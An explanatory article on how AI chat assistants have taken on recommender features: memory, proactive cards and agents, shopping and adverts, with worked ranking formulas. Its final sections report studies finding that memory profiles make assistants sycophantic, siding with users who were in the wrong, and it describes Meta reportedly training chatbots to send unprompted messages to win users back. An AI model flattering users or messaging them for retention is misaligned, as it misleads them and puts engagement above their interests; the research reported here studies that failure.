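# Personalized Feeds, Shopping and Advertising in AI Chat Assistants

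## How do chat assistants and recommender systems differ, and what has brought them together?

A chat assistant is a product, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, in which a language model answers and acts for a user in conversation. A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user by predicting what the user will do with them. Recommender systems choose what appears in Facebook's news feed and on YouTube's home page. For most of their history, assistants and recommenders did different jobs, and companies built them in different ways. Since 2025, assistants have taken on some of the recommender's work. They keep a record of each user, make suggestions without being asked, recommend products and carry adverts.

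### How companies make an assistant

A language model is first trained to predict text. Engineers feed a neural network a very large body of writing. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next. After trillions of such steps the model can continue almost any text plausibly, but this alone doesn't make it useful to talk to. It may follow a question with an answer or with five more questions, since both patterns occur in writing.

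Post-training, the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text, shapes how it behaves as an assistant. Usually the company first trains the model on sample conversations with good replies. Then the model writes two or more replies to the same request, and a judge picks the best one. The judge may be a paid rater, a specialist, or another model working from written guidelines.

People cannot judge every reply that a model produces during training, so the company uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores replies. In the common version, the gap between two scores stands for the odds that a judge would prefer one reply to the other: equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. The assistant now writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and further training makes the high-scoring sort more likely. (For mathematics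 and code, where software can check the result, companies also reward correct answers directly.)

The source of the choices therefore matters a great deal. If a company replaced its raters' verdicts with records of which replies kept users chatting, the same procedure would run unchanged but produce a different assistant.

### How a recommender ranks

Platforms keep most details of their recommenders secret, but *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) reconstructs a common design from company blog posts, employees' papers, journalism and leaked documents. Automated filters first remove forbidden material. A fast, rough model then cuts what may be millions of items down to about 500 candidates. For each candidate, a larger model predicts how likely the user is to like it, comment on it, share it and so on. Engineers train these models on records of past behaviour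 to predict behaviour accurately.

The ranking itself comes from a weighted sum:

score = Σ wᵢ · P(actionᵢ)

Here P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability that the user will take action *i* if shown the item, and wᵢ is the weight the company gives that action. An action that signals dislike, such as asking to see fewer similar posts, gets a negative weight. The system sorts the candidates by score and then usually adjusts the order slightly, for instance to break up a run of posts by one author.

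Suppose a feed has room for one more post and two candidates, a bread recipe and a complaint about a local tax. The user is more likely to like the recipe but more likely to reply to the complaint. A like always has a weight of 1, and the company tries two weights for a reply. The numbers are invented.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | Score if a reply weighs 2 | Score if a reply weighs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
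| Bread recipe | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.20 + 0.02 = **0.22** | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 |
| Tax complaint | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.17 | 0.05 + 0.30 = **0.35** |

The recipe ranks above the complaint with the lower weight and below it with the higher one. The two tie when a reply weighs exactly 3. The user's tastes and the model's predictions are the same in both columns, and only the weight, which the company chooses, is different.

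Platforms occasionally publish their real weights. Twitter was the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. The company, now X, released the code of a new feed in January 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of a later version of that code, found that the system makes about sixty predictions for every post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and reporting the post −234. These weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of past actions, so some users were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. If the model predicts a one-in-a-thousand chance that a viewer will report a post, the post loses 0.234 points, roughly what a 47% chance of a like would add.

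The same code contains a change similar to the one in the table. X raised the weight on a reply from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other, on the assumption that conversation among acquaintances is worth more to the feed.

When critics complain that a platform "optimises for engagement", they mean these weighted terms. Thorburn and colleagues point out that no real platform uses them alone, and that companies add other terms, such as ones that push down low-quality news. The adverts between the posts come from a separate recommender with its own objectives.

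### Engagement, retention and the trouble with proxies

Engagement is how much people use a product, measured by things such as clicks, messages sent or time spent. Retention is the share of users who come back after a given time, such as a day or a month. Companies also track daily active users, the number of different people who use the product on a given day. That number can rise while retention falls if new users arrive faster than existing ones leave.

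A company runs an A/B test to find out whether a change affects any of these numbers. It gives different versions of the product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares their behaviour. One group might get the feed with a reply weight of 2 and the other the feed with a weight of 5. If more of the second group are still using the product a month later, the company keeps the higher weight. Because users were assigned at random, the company can attribute a difference too large to be chance to the weight. Some platforms automate the search for better weights. Thorburn and colleagues report that Google and LinkedIn have used algorithms to choose the weights that most improve one overriding measure, such as retention. A feed can therefore be tuned to increase retention even if its formula has no term for it.

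All these measures are easy to collect. What a person gains from an hour on a feed is much harder to observe, so companies optimise a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want. A decent proxy usually moves with its target, but the two can diverge even when no one is acting in bad faith.

The same action can have opposite causes. People reply to posts that interest them and to posts that infuriate them, and a single predicted probability, P(reply), covers both. 404 Media reported that on X, an angry answer to a politician's press release counts as engagement and brings more such posts. The article covered a study in which researchers asked X users about their values and then examined their feeds. Posts from accounts the users had chosen to follow reflected their stated values, while posts the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with them.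 Stated values are also an imperfect measure of what people want, because people may enjoy quarrels that they would never list among their values.

Picking only the highest-scoring posts makes the problem worse. Even if replies track quality fairly well across all posts, a ranker shows only the top few out of hundreds, and posts whose reply rate is high for reasons unrelated to quality are concentrated there. The more selective the ranker is, the more common these posts are among its picks. Authors then notice which posts spread and write more like them. A layout change can also make a measure less useful. If a platform enlarges its like button, people press it more readily, and the company learns less from each like.

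Assistants also have a proxy problem, since a judge's preference between two replies only stands in for their quality, and judges can be charmed or misled. But assistants and recommender systems use different proxies, which fail in different ways.

### The old division, and how it narrowed

Chat assistants used to respond only when a user asked for something. When OpenAI launched Pulse, a feature that sends users updates they have not requested, its *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) said that using ChatGPT had until then "always meant coming to ask a question". Because each reply followed a request, raters could judge whether the reply served that request, and the company trained the model on their judgements.

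A recommender had no request to go by. It chose from existing items, and the company learned whether it had chosen well by watching what people did next. This behavioural data comes in enormous quantities, costs almost nothing to collect, and comes from the users themselves, whereas someone rating a chat assistant's replies is often a stranger to the person who asked. However, it records what people did, but not whether they were glad they did it. Neither source of training is plainly better, and they reward different things. A rater who spots the error can mark down a pleasant but wrong reply, while a click doesn't show whether the content was right.

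ChatGPT is the clearest example of how the division has narrowed. A recommender needs a record of its user, and ChatGPT gained one through memory, which stores information from earlier chats and gives it to the model in later ones. In an example from OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), a parent mentions that her toddler loves jellyfish, and when she later asks for help with a birthday card, she gets a jellyfish in a party hat. With Pulse, ChatGPT also began choosing what to show users without being asked. OpenAI then added goods that people could buy inside the chat, announced in *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), and a trial of adverts, announced in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Its latest assistants, called dots, "find ways to help before you ask", according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

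Part of the motive was financial, since most users don't pay and serving them is expensive. Soon after the advert trial began, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users and just over 50 million subscribers, or about one subscriber for every 18 users. In December 2026, DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, relaying a Bloomberg report, put the figures at over 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying users, or about one in every 12 users.

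Recommender systems have also adopted technology from language models. X now ranks its For You feed with a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, which its engineers adapted from the published language model Grok-1. The transformer predicts engagement with each post, and the feed ranks posts by a weighted sum of these predictions. The use of similar models in feeds and assistants is therefore poor evidence that they share an objective.

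The main steps on ChatGPT's side came within about eighteen months:

- **10 April 2025:** OpenAI extends memory from a list of saved facts to all of a user's past conversations, for paying users first.
- **25 September 2025:** OpenAI releases Pulse to subscribers on its Pro plan. (The company later announced, on its help page *ChatGPT Pulse*, that Pulse would close and that scheduled tasks would take over its daily updates.)
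- **29 September 2025:** OpenAI opens in-chat checkout to users in the United States.
- **9 February 2026:** OpenAI starts testing adverts in the United States, on its free tier and its cheaper Go plan.
- **29 September 2026:** OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives a figure of 1.2 billion weekly users; on the same day the company launches dots with *Introducing dots*.

These events don't show what OpenAI trains its language model to do. A company could order a page of suggestions by predicted clicks and pick adverts by expected income, but train the model that writes the answers only on raters' judgements of quality. Another company could have no adverts or feed and still train its model on whether users return the next day. The product feature, the advertising system and the model can each have a different objective, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. Are companies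 starting to train the assistants themselves for the recommender industry's objectives, mainly engagement and retention, and how does commercial pressure affect the answers users get?

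## How does an assistant decide what to show a user who has not asked?

A user's question determines what an assistant responds to and when. Without a question, the product's designers need another way to choose the subject and a rule for when to show the user the result. A proactive recommendation is one the user did not ask for at that moment. OpenAI's Pulse, which gave ChatGPT subscribers a page of suggestions each morning, is a good example because the company described most of the steps in producing them.

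Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications at the time of the launch, made the case for building it in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*. She pointed out that people who use a chat window have to know what AI can do and then give it specific instructions. Wealthy people employ assistants who anticipate their needs, she wrote, while the average American household spends nearly 20 hours a week on domestic work, logistics and errands. In *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025), Axios cautioned that not everyone would want a chatbot that speaks first, and brought up Clippy, the cartoon paperclip that offered unrequested help in Microsoft Office.

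### One card's way through Pulse

Isaac Seiler was one of the college students who tried Pulse for OpenAI before its release. He had been talking to ChatGPT about arranging his time off during a grant period in Taiwan. The next day, although he hadn't asked about trains, Pulse showed him a card headed "Book Smarter: Align Breaks With Train Releases", which suggested planning his long weekends around the dates when train tickets go on sale. OpenAI published the card with his comment that it was several steps ahead of his own conversation.

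The card began overnight, when ChatGPT looked for subjects that might be useful to him. OpenAI lists five kinds of signal that it used:

- **Memories:** what ChatGPT had stored from the user's earlier chats. Pulse didn't work with memory switched off.
- **Card interactions:** reactions to earlier cards, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down.
- **Requests:** what the user had typed after tapping a button marked "Curate".
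- **Connected apps:** Gmail and Google Calendar at first, and only if the user had switched them on.
- **News and trends:** current subjects, including ones adjacent to what the user had explored before.

Seiler's card evidently came from his chat history. If a user had connected a calendar, an entry for a trip could have prompted a similar card with restaurants near the hotel. OpenAI gave no weights for the five signals, so outsiders can't work out how many thumbs down would have outweighed a strong interest in a user's chats. X's published code does allow that kind of calculation.

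ChatGPT then did the research and wrote the card for Seiler, who may have been its only reader. A recommender system can learn about a post from the thousands of people who have already seen it. Here, the system could learn something about Seiler's interest in trains from his reaction, but it didn't have clicks from many readers to help it judge whether the card was good.

Safety checks then screened the topics for content that broke OpenAI's policies, but they did not test whether a card was useful. OpenAI warned that some cards would not be useful, such as tips for a project the user had already finished. Neither its launch announcement nor its help page includes a figure for how often that happened.

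ChatGPT's Pulse feature showed users five to 10 cards each morning, according to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Feature Offers Users a Personalized Daily Briefing* (2025). Platformer's *ChatGPT develops a Pulse* describes a press demonstration in which the cards included ideas for Halloween costumes, sights to see on a trip to Arizona, and the pescatarian dishes at a restaurant where the user planned to have dinner.

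Seiler could now open the card, ask a follow-up question, save it, rate it, or comment on it. He could also request something specific for the next day, and OpenAI aimed to include it in the morning if he asked before 10 p.m. Pulse sometimes displayed questions to help shape the next day's page. One screen offered a choice between family-friendly hotels, "one-of-a-kind experiences" and affordable options. If he did nothing, the card disappeared at the end of the day. Pulse used any feedback he gave in the following night's search.

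In the student trial, many students began to find Pulse useful only once they had told ChatGPT what they wanted to see, even though the product is designed so that users don't have to ask. OpenAI responded by adding more ways to give feedback.

### A feed with an end

Pulse looked like a feed, and Platformer called it "a new feed to scroll" in a headline, but it had an end. After the last card, users saw a screen reading "That's all for today", with a short list of subjects ChatGPT was considering for the next morning and a box for other ideas. OpenAI said the page's purpose was "not to keep you scrolling".

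With at most ten cards a day, no choice of cards could keep a user on the page for two hours, while a social media feed always has another item to show. Users could also name the subjects they wanted in ordinary words instead of relying on the system to infer their tastes from clicks, as many feeds do.

The fixed end did much less to limit other kinds of engagement than it did to limit scrolling. Each card could also start a chat with no fixed end, and was, as Bloomberg put it, "possibly an excuse to begin a conversation". People had a reason to look every day because cards expired after a day and Pulse previewed the next day's subjects. This does not prove that OpenAI designed Pulse to raise retention, since old cards go stale and a morning page is a sensible form for a briefing. But a company can cap scrolling and still strongly want people to return every day, and it could have tuned the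 choice of cards for either usefulness or return visits without visibly changing the design.

OpenAI did not publish a measure that Pulse was built to maximise. It said the goal was to balance familiar topics with new ones. It mentioned ratings only as an example of card interactions, so it is unclear whether the system also recorded which cards people opened.

A thumbs down could change the next day's Pulse page without changing the language model that wrote it. If the privacy setting "Improve the model for everyone" was on, OpenAI trained on interactions and conversations from Pulse that had become part of the user's chat history. A card joined the history when the user saved it or asked a follow-up question, so a card that expired unopened would have stayed out of training. OpenAI did not train on the contents of Gmail or Calendar, whatever the setting.

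That rule specifies which data OpenAI could use, but not whether training would reward cards for accuracy or for leading to a conversation.

### Why OpenAI closed it

When OpenAI launched Pulse, it hoped to bring it to the cheaper Plus plan and eventually to everyone, but almost nine months later only Pro subscribers had it. On 17 June 2026, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) that Pro subscribers would lose Pulse in 14 days and that scheduled tasks would replace it. OpenAI's index of help articles, *ChatGPT*, now includes scheduled tasks but no longer lists Pulse.

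OpenAI gave two reasons. It had learned that proactive features are most useful when they are personal, lead to action and let the user direct them. It had also seen "strong engagement with tasks" after adding them to the Pulse page, and took this to mean that people value having a dedicated place for this kind of work.

The second reason treats use as a proxy for value. The inference may well be right, since people who set up a reminder presumably want to be reminded, but OpenAI released no figures and did not compare tasks with cards. Everyone it observed was also paying for one of its most expensive plans. Cost is another possible explanation, though OpenAI didn't mention it. Pulse did research every night for people who might never look at the result. OpenAI considered engagement when deciding which feature to keep, which is very different from using it to rank the cards, and even more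 different from using it to train the model.

### When the user sets the subject

A scheduled task starts with an instruction. When someone types "Let me know when my package is delivered", ChatGPT sets up an hourly check of their Gmail. VentureBeat, in *ChatGPT Pulse delivers daily personalized research*, described Pulse as a continuation of Tasks, an earlier feature that let users schedule activities.

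It is much easier to judge whether the assistant did well when the subject is settled in advance, because a written instruction gives raters something to judge the result against, as a question does in ordinary chat. A message sent before the parcel has arrived, for example, is plainly a mistake. There was no such test for Seiler's card. He liked it, but another student might reasonably have found advice on train tickets presumptuous.

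The system still has to decide when to notify the user in some tasks, which monitor a web page or an app and are supposed to send a notification only when they find something worth reporting. These tasks can draw on what earlier runs found, and they stop once they meet an end condition. The limits described in OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* keep the volume down. Free users can have three active tasks, each running at most once a day, while Pro subscribers can have 15, each running up to once an hour. Users on Plus, Pro and the plans for organisations can also have ChatGPT respond to events, such as a new email from a certain sender.

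Tasks that a user neglects may pause automatically, which helps avoid pestering people. An app seeking return visits would be more likely to send extra notifications to people who had stopped engaging. But pausing also saves OpenAI computing time, so the rule isn't proof that the company is showing restraint.

Leaving the subject to the user brings back the problem Simo described, that people don't know what to ask for. On the day of the change, Bonifacic (2026), who covers technology for a living, admitted in *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* that he had never thought to ask ChatGPT to do something in the future.

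The two designs also overlap more than the change of name suggests. OpenAI told people who missed Pulse to ask for daily suggestions, based on their past chats and emails, "that I might find useful or interesting". Someone who does this has agreed to receive a briefing, but ChatGPT is again choosing the subjects, from much the same material as before. Connecting a bank account to ChatGPT's finance feature may also create a weekly update task that the user didn't ask for. OpenAI has a help entry for people wondering why they received one, and they can pause or delete it.

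### What dots do unasked, and when a message is worth sending

Dots, the agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, go further than a scheduled task. An agent is a system that uses software to carry out a job with many steps. A user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do on its own. The dot has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working between conversations, then returns the results for review. At launch, OpenAI offered dots to adults on its Pro and Business Premium plans, except Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

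Since late October, Pro subscribers in the United States have been able to exchange text messages with their dot, and the dot can text first. *Your Google Messages chats are getting a ChatGPT upgrade* (Sood, 2026) describes texts about tasks the user has already assigned, such as watching a product's price and texting when it drops. OpenAI's release notes use the broader phrase "updates that may be relevant for you", and the company's slogan about finding ways to help before the user asks is broader still. The documented examples are closer to a scheduled task than to Pulse, because the user picks the goal and the dot picks the steps and the timing. OpenAI's wording would also allow the dot to pick new subjects.

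A text is harder to ignore than a card on a page, so it ought to meet a higher standard. A little arithmetic shows how much higher. Let *p* be the probability that a suggestion is useful, *b* the benefit if it is, and *c* the cost of the interruption if it isn't. Showing it does more good than harm on average when

p · b > (1 − p) · c, or equivalently p > c / (b + c)

Suppose a useful suggestion saves the user two minutes (the numbers are invented). A useless card takes five seconds to skip, so a card is worth showing whenever its chance of being useful is above 5/125, or 4%. A useless text breaks the user's concentration and wastes a minute, which raises the threshold to 60/180, or 33%. A suggestion with a 20% chance of being useful therefore belongs on the morning page but shouldn't be sent as a text. Suggestions take very little time to ignore in a feature that OpenAI added in October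 to Codex, its programming assistant. The feature places a suggested next message in the user's text box, where the user can accept it with the Tab key or type something else.

The share of unwanted suggestions is therefore hard to interpret on its own. With these numbers, a page of cards could save its reader time even if nine in ten were useless, while a stream of texts would be worth having by only a modest margin if half were wrong.

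A company with a different objective would fill in the formula differently. If it cared only about visits, it would count any message that brought the user back as a benefit, whether or not the message was useful. Against that it would weigh only the risk that the user turns notifications off, ignoring the minute of lost concentration. The same software, with the same estimate of what the user likes, would then send many more messages.

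### Google's morning briefing

Google's Daily Brief is similar to Pulse but is still running. Google announced it in May 2026 in *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026). Gemini compiles the briefing each morning from the user's Gmail, calendar and past chats. According to Google's *Daily Brief*, users could not change the delivery time.

The page opens with "Top of mind", a list of items that need action soon. A section for other items with dates follows, and then "Looking ahead", where Gemini suggests steps towards longer-term goals. Users can mark an item as complete, dismiss it, chat about it or rate it as helpful or not, and Google uses these responses to adjust later briefings.

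Most of this relies less on guesswork than Pulse did. An inbox is full of items like a school form due on Friday, whose deadline doesn't depend on the parent's tastes. Only "Looking ahead" has to infer what someone wants out of life from their messages, and there Gemini can make the same mistakes as Pulse.

Google's announcement described the briefing as opt-in, whereas its help page described it as automatic for eligible users. Both can be true, because users first have to connect their Google apps and turn on memory, and after that the briefing arrives unless they switch it off. Google later dropped the paid subscription requirement in the United States, as Li reported in *Gemini app makes Daily Brief free in the US* (2026). Google also sends a notification each morning, which users can disable separately.

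Google said it designed the briefing to be the user's "first stop every day". A product team would naturally measure that kind of habit by counting how many people come back. We can't tell from this goal how Gemini picks the items or what Google rewards when it trains the model.

### Meta's messages to people who have stopped writing

Meta's approach focused much more on getting users to return. *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (SiliconANGLE, July 2025) relayed a Business Insider report on a project called Omni. Chatbots that people had made with Meta's AI Studio, such as a chef who suggests recipes, would send friendly follow-up messages on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. The aims included re-engaging users and raising retention.

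According to The Decoder, a bot could write first only to someone who had sent it at least five messages within 14 days. It could send only one follow-up and had to stop if the user didn't answer. Meta confirmed that it had tested the messages. TechCentral.ie described the time limit slightly differently, as 14 days from the first interaction.

These rules limit how much a bot can annoy anyone, but they select people by how much they have used it. Five messages in a fortnight suggest that someone likes talking to the chef, but not that they need to hear from it today. Pulse at least began by looking for a subject that might be worth raising, whereas a Meta bot could restart a conversation by referring to an old one or asking about a related topic.

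Omni was also more closely tied to model training than anything in Pulse's published design. The details came from training materials at Alignerr, which supplies Meta with labelled data, and Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* called Omni a training project. So Meta was apparently teaching its chatbots to write unprompted messages, as well as setting a timer for sending them. The training would have taught them to bring people back only to the extent that the guidelines for Alignerr's workers called for it, or that Meta later used reply rates in training. The reports describe a test and don't establish that Meta made the messages a general feature.

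### Sora's feed and the meaning of "not time spent"

OpenAI also ran a conventional recommender system in its Sora app, released in September 2025, which let people make short videos with AI and scroll through other people's. *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (Michigan Public, 2026) described the app as a bid for the attention, and potentially the advertising money, that go to TikTok and Instagram. At launch, OpenAI tried to distance Sora from those feeds, promising that it was "not optimizing for time spent in feed" and that it had designed the app to get people to create videos instead of just watching them.

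According to OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026), the system ranked videos by predicting whether a user might like to see them and "riff off" them. It drew on what the user had posted, liked, commented on and remixed, and could also draw on their ChatGPT history unless they turned this off. It also used other people's responses to a video, including views and likes, and the author's followers and past success. Videos from people the user knew ranked above those from strangers. Users could also tell the feed in plain language what they were in the mood for, and from time to time the app asked about their wellbeing and offered to let them adjust what they saw.

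OpenAI's feed used views and likes as inputs to a prediction, as other feeds do, but a system can use view counts to predict something other than viewing. Feeds commonly rank items by a weighted sum of predictions. In those terms, OpenAI was describing a large weight on the probability of a remix and none on the minutes a user would spend watching.

Remixing is a different objective from time spent, but it is still engagement, and each remix adds another video to the feed. It may also be a better proxy than watching time, since making something takes more intention than letting the next clip play. However, it could favour clips that are easy to copy over ones that people are glad to have seen. OpenAI recognised a version of this danger and reserved the right to remove low-quality posts made mainly as engagement bait.

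There was little time to see how well this worked in the feed. OpenAI shut the app on 26 April 2026, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The company cited growing demand for computing power and a shift in its research towards robotics, while CBS News, in *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that the app was losing popularity. Neither explanation makes clear whether people tired of the ranking or of the videos.

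## How does memory change what an assistant says, and where else does the data go?

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Training fixed its internal numbers before release, and conversations don't change them. If ChatGPT gets the name of a returning user's dog right, the product included that name in the text it gave the model before the model replied.

Everything the model reads before it answers is its context. This includes the company's instructions, the current conversation and, when memory is on, some text about the user. The model then draws a reply from a probability distribution:

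P(reply | m, q; θ)

Here q is the conversation so far, m is the stored material about this user, and θ stands for the model's internal numbers, which are the same for everyone using that model. Memory affects the answer only through m. Two people who type the same question can get different answers because the product has put different text in front of the question.

### What goes into the context

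ChatGPT's first memory feature, released in 2024, kept a list of separate facts. It usually added a fact only on a strong cue, such as a user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the list missed whatever the user hadn't flagged, and its entries became outdated. In 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reviews past chats and records what seems worth keeping. The version released in June 2026 also revises old entries, so after July the planned trip is recorded as a past one.

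A summary loses detail, so ChatGPT can also search earlier chats for passages relevant to the question and add them to the context. It can do the same with uploaded files and with connected apps such as Gmail. In May, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) announced a new default model that made more use of all three sources. Paying users got this first, and free users got it in June, with fewer past chats to draw on.

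According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT searches a user's history only when this is likely to improve the answer. It may also use stored memories to write a better web search, such as by adding a dietary preference to a query about restaurants. In that case, memory affects which pages the model reads as well as how it writes.

OpenAI hasn't published the exact text it puts in the context, but academic researchers have built simpler memory systems. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) adapted one for an experiment. A model reads a person's chats about 5,000 tokens at a time and builds a profile as it goes. The profile then goes into the context with an instruction to personalise the reply.

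A "Sources" list may appear under a personalised answer, but it can omit some of what ChatGPT used, such as past chats it searched. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and choosing "Don't mention this again" leaves the original source in place. To get an answer without personalisation, users can open a temporary chat and choose "Unpersonalized", although OpenAI may still use limited context in rare, high-risk safety situations.

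Google can start with far more data. Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature lets people connect Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube, contacts, payment data and Google Search history. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* describes how Gemini may use a photo library to infer a user's interests, their relationships to the people in the pictures, and where they have been, by matching their face to locations and times. A person who has never used a chatbot could connect ten years of email and have a detailed profile on the first day.

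Google first offered Personal Intelligence to paying subscribers in the United States (*Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*). By August 2026, it was extending the feature to adults with personal accounts everywhere except the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria. In November, *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely yours* (Stein, 2026) announced that users could also connect Wallet, Drive and the Gemini app to AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search. Newsroom America's *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (2026) adds that ideas users explore in either Gemini or AI Mode will then carry over to the other.

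### One question, two answers

To show what memory does, OpenAI published several questions that ChatGPT answered twice. In one, a user asks for help planning a July work trip to Singapore with a few free days at the end. ChatGPT has stored from earlier chats that the user likes wildlife photography, needs strong air conditioning and prefers a quiet dinner to a crowded bar.

| | Without memory | With memory |
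|---|---|---|
| Main outing on day 2 | Chinatown, Kampong Glam and Little India | A bird park, a river wildlife park and a night safari |
| First dinner | A hawker centre with more than 80 food stalls | A restaurant that takes reservations |
| Sentosa, the resort island | An option for day 3 | Skip it, unless the user wants a beach |
| Hotel | Compares neighbourhoods | Treats strong air conditioning as essential |

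The second plan suits this traveller much better, and they didn't have to repeat their preferences. But it puts hawker centres at the bottom of its ranking because the traveller dislikes cramped seating, even though many visitors would count them among the best reasons to go to Singapore. A human friend might have suggested making an exception here. The reply does at least include the reason, so the traveller can object.

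In another pair, closer to shopping, a diver asks what to buy so that the flash on an underwater camera sets its own exposure. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a checklist of parts and a rule for making them fit together. With memory, it has the make of the diver's camera, housing and two types of flash, and it recommends a specific trigger by product code. It also warns that probably no single trigger will work fully with both types. The specific recommendation is more useful if it's right, but it leaves the diver fewer alternatives to compare.

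OpenAI chose these examples to advertise the feature, so they don't show how often memory helps. It also published an example of memory failing. A user who has returned home to California asks for a takeaway that is still open, and ChatGPT uses an old memory and suggests all-night restaurants in Singapore.

OpenAI's test scores are a rougher but broader measure. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, recall of facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8% between the 2025 and 2026 systems, adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy as time passes from 52.2% to 75.1%. The newer system still failed to follow the user's preferences in more than a quarter of the preference tests, though test questions may be harder than ordinary ones.

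### One user's data and everyone's model

The diver's answer changed because m changed. The same data could also change θ if OpenAI used the diver's chats in training, which would affect the answers other people get. If the diver deletes the stored camera details, the assistant can write its next reply without them, but the deletion doesn't undo any change that training has already made to θ.

Both companies use chats for memory and for training, under separate settings, so a user can keep memory on and opt out of training, or turn memory off and still have their chats used for training. OpenAI's training setting is "Improve the model for everyone", the same one it used for Pulse, and in personal accounts it also covers remembered information. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on content from its business and education plans.

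Google says that it doesn't train generative models directly on a user's Gmail inbox, Drive files or photo library. But Gemini may answer questions using summaries, excerpts and inferences drawn from those sources, and Google does train on these if a setting called Keep Activity is on. If an email is short or especially relevant, the "summary" may be the email itself, so Google could train on a two-line message from a friend that helped Gemini answer a question about dinner.

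### Memories in the wrong place

A stored fact can be correct but irrelevant to a request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) tests how assistants use remembered preferences and sorts memories by how they bear on a request. Suppose a user likes Sichuan food and is vegetarian. By the paper's standard, the assistant should ignore the taste for Sichuan food when the user asks about the weather. When the user orders a meal, the assistant may bring up that taste and must take the vegetarianism into account.

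OpenAI's three measures mostly test the last kind of case. They check whether ChatGPT used a fact it should have used and whether the fact was still current. As OpenAI describes them, they don't penalise a reply for including a true but irrelevant detail, so a system tuned only to score well on them could learn to mention the user's diet too often.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,700 cases built from long dialogue histories to test for three faults: using a memory where it is irrelevant, repeating it, and sycophancy, meaning that the assistant tells users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them. Across several models and several ways of adding memory, these faults were widespread once memory was present. The models tended to fetch memories they didn't need and then give them too much attention. Correcting replies after the model had written them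 helped only a little and often removed useful personalisation too.

The last result suggests that companies can't solve the problem just by reducing personalisation. A filter that removed every mention of the user's diet would keep it out of weather forecasts, but also out of dinner orders, where it matters. The system has to judge relevance case by case, and the tested models failed at this.

### Does a profile make an assistant more agreeable?

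Jain and colleagues studied sycophancy using real users' chats. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used the researchers' chatbot, which ran on GPT 4.1 Mini, for whatever they would normally ask an assistant. Each student made 90 queries on average. The researchers then gave these histories to five models, along with requests for advice that the students hadn't written.

The requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked ten posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and rewrote them so that any student could have sent them. Each ended with some version of "Was I wrong?". A reply counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. Another model, GPT-4o, graded the replies, and its grades matched the majority verdict of three human judges in 81.5% of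 a sample of 300.

Each model answered with no context, with a student's full chat history, and with a short memory profile distilled from that history. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with full chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
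| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro sided fully with the user in under a third of its replies without a profile and in roughly three quarters with one. GPT 4.1 Mini's rate rose less, but it started higher.

Jain and colleagues suggest that the models' flattery may have come more from the instruction to personalise, which accompanied the profile, than from the facts in the profile. The profile was a digest of the chat history, so it can't have held more information about the student, yet in three models it had a much larger effect than the history did. An instruction to tailor advice may act as a request to be nice. Giving the models the same instruction with an empty profile or a stranger's would settle the matter, but the experiment didn't include that condition.

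In a fourth condition, the researchers filled the context with conversations that contained nothing about the student. This alone raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout, so some of the effect of a long history may come from its length. In the two models where the researchers could check, a more accurate understanding of the student's personality had no significant association with sycophancy.

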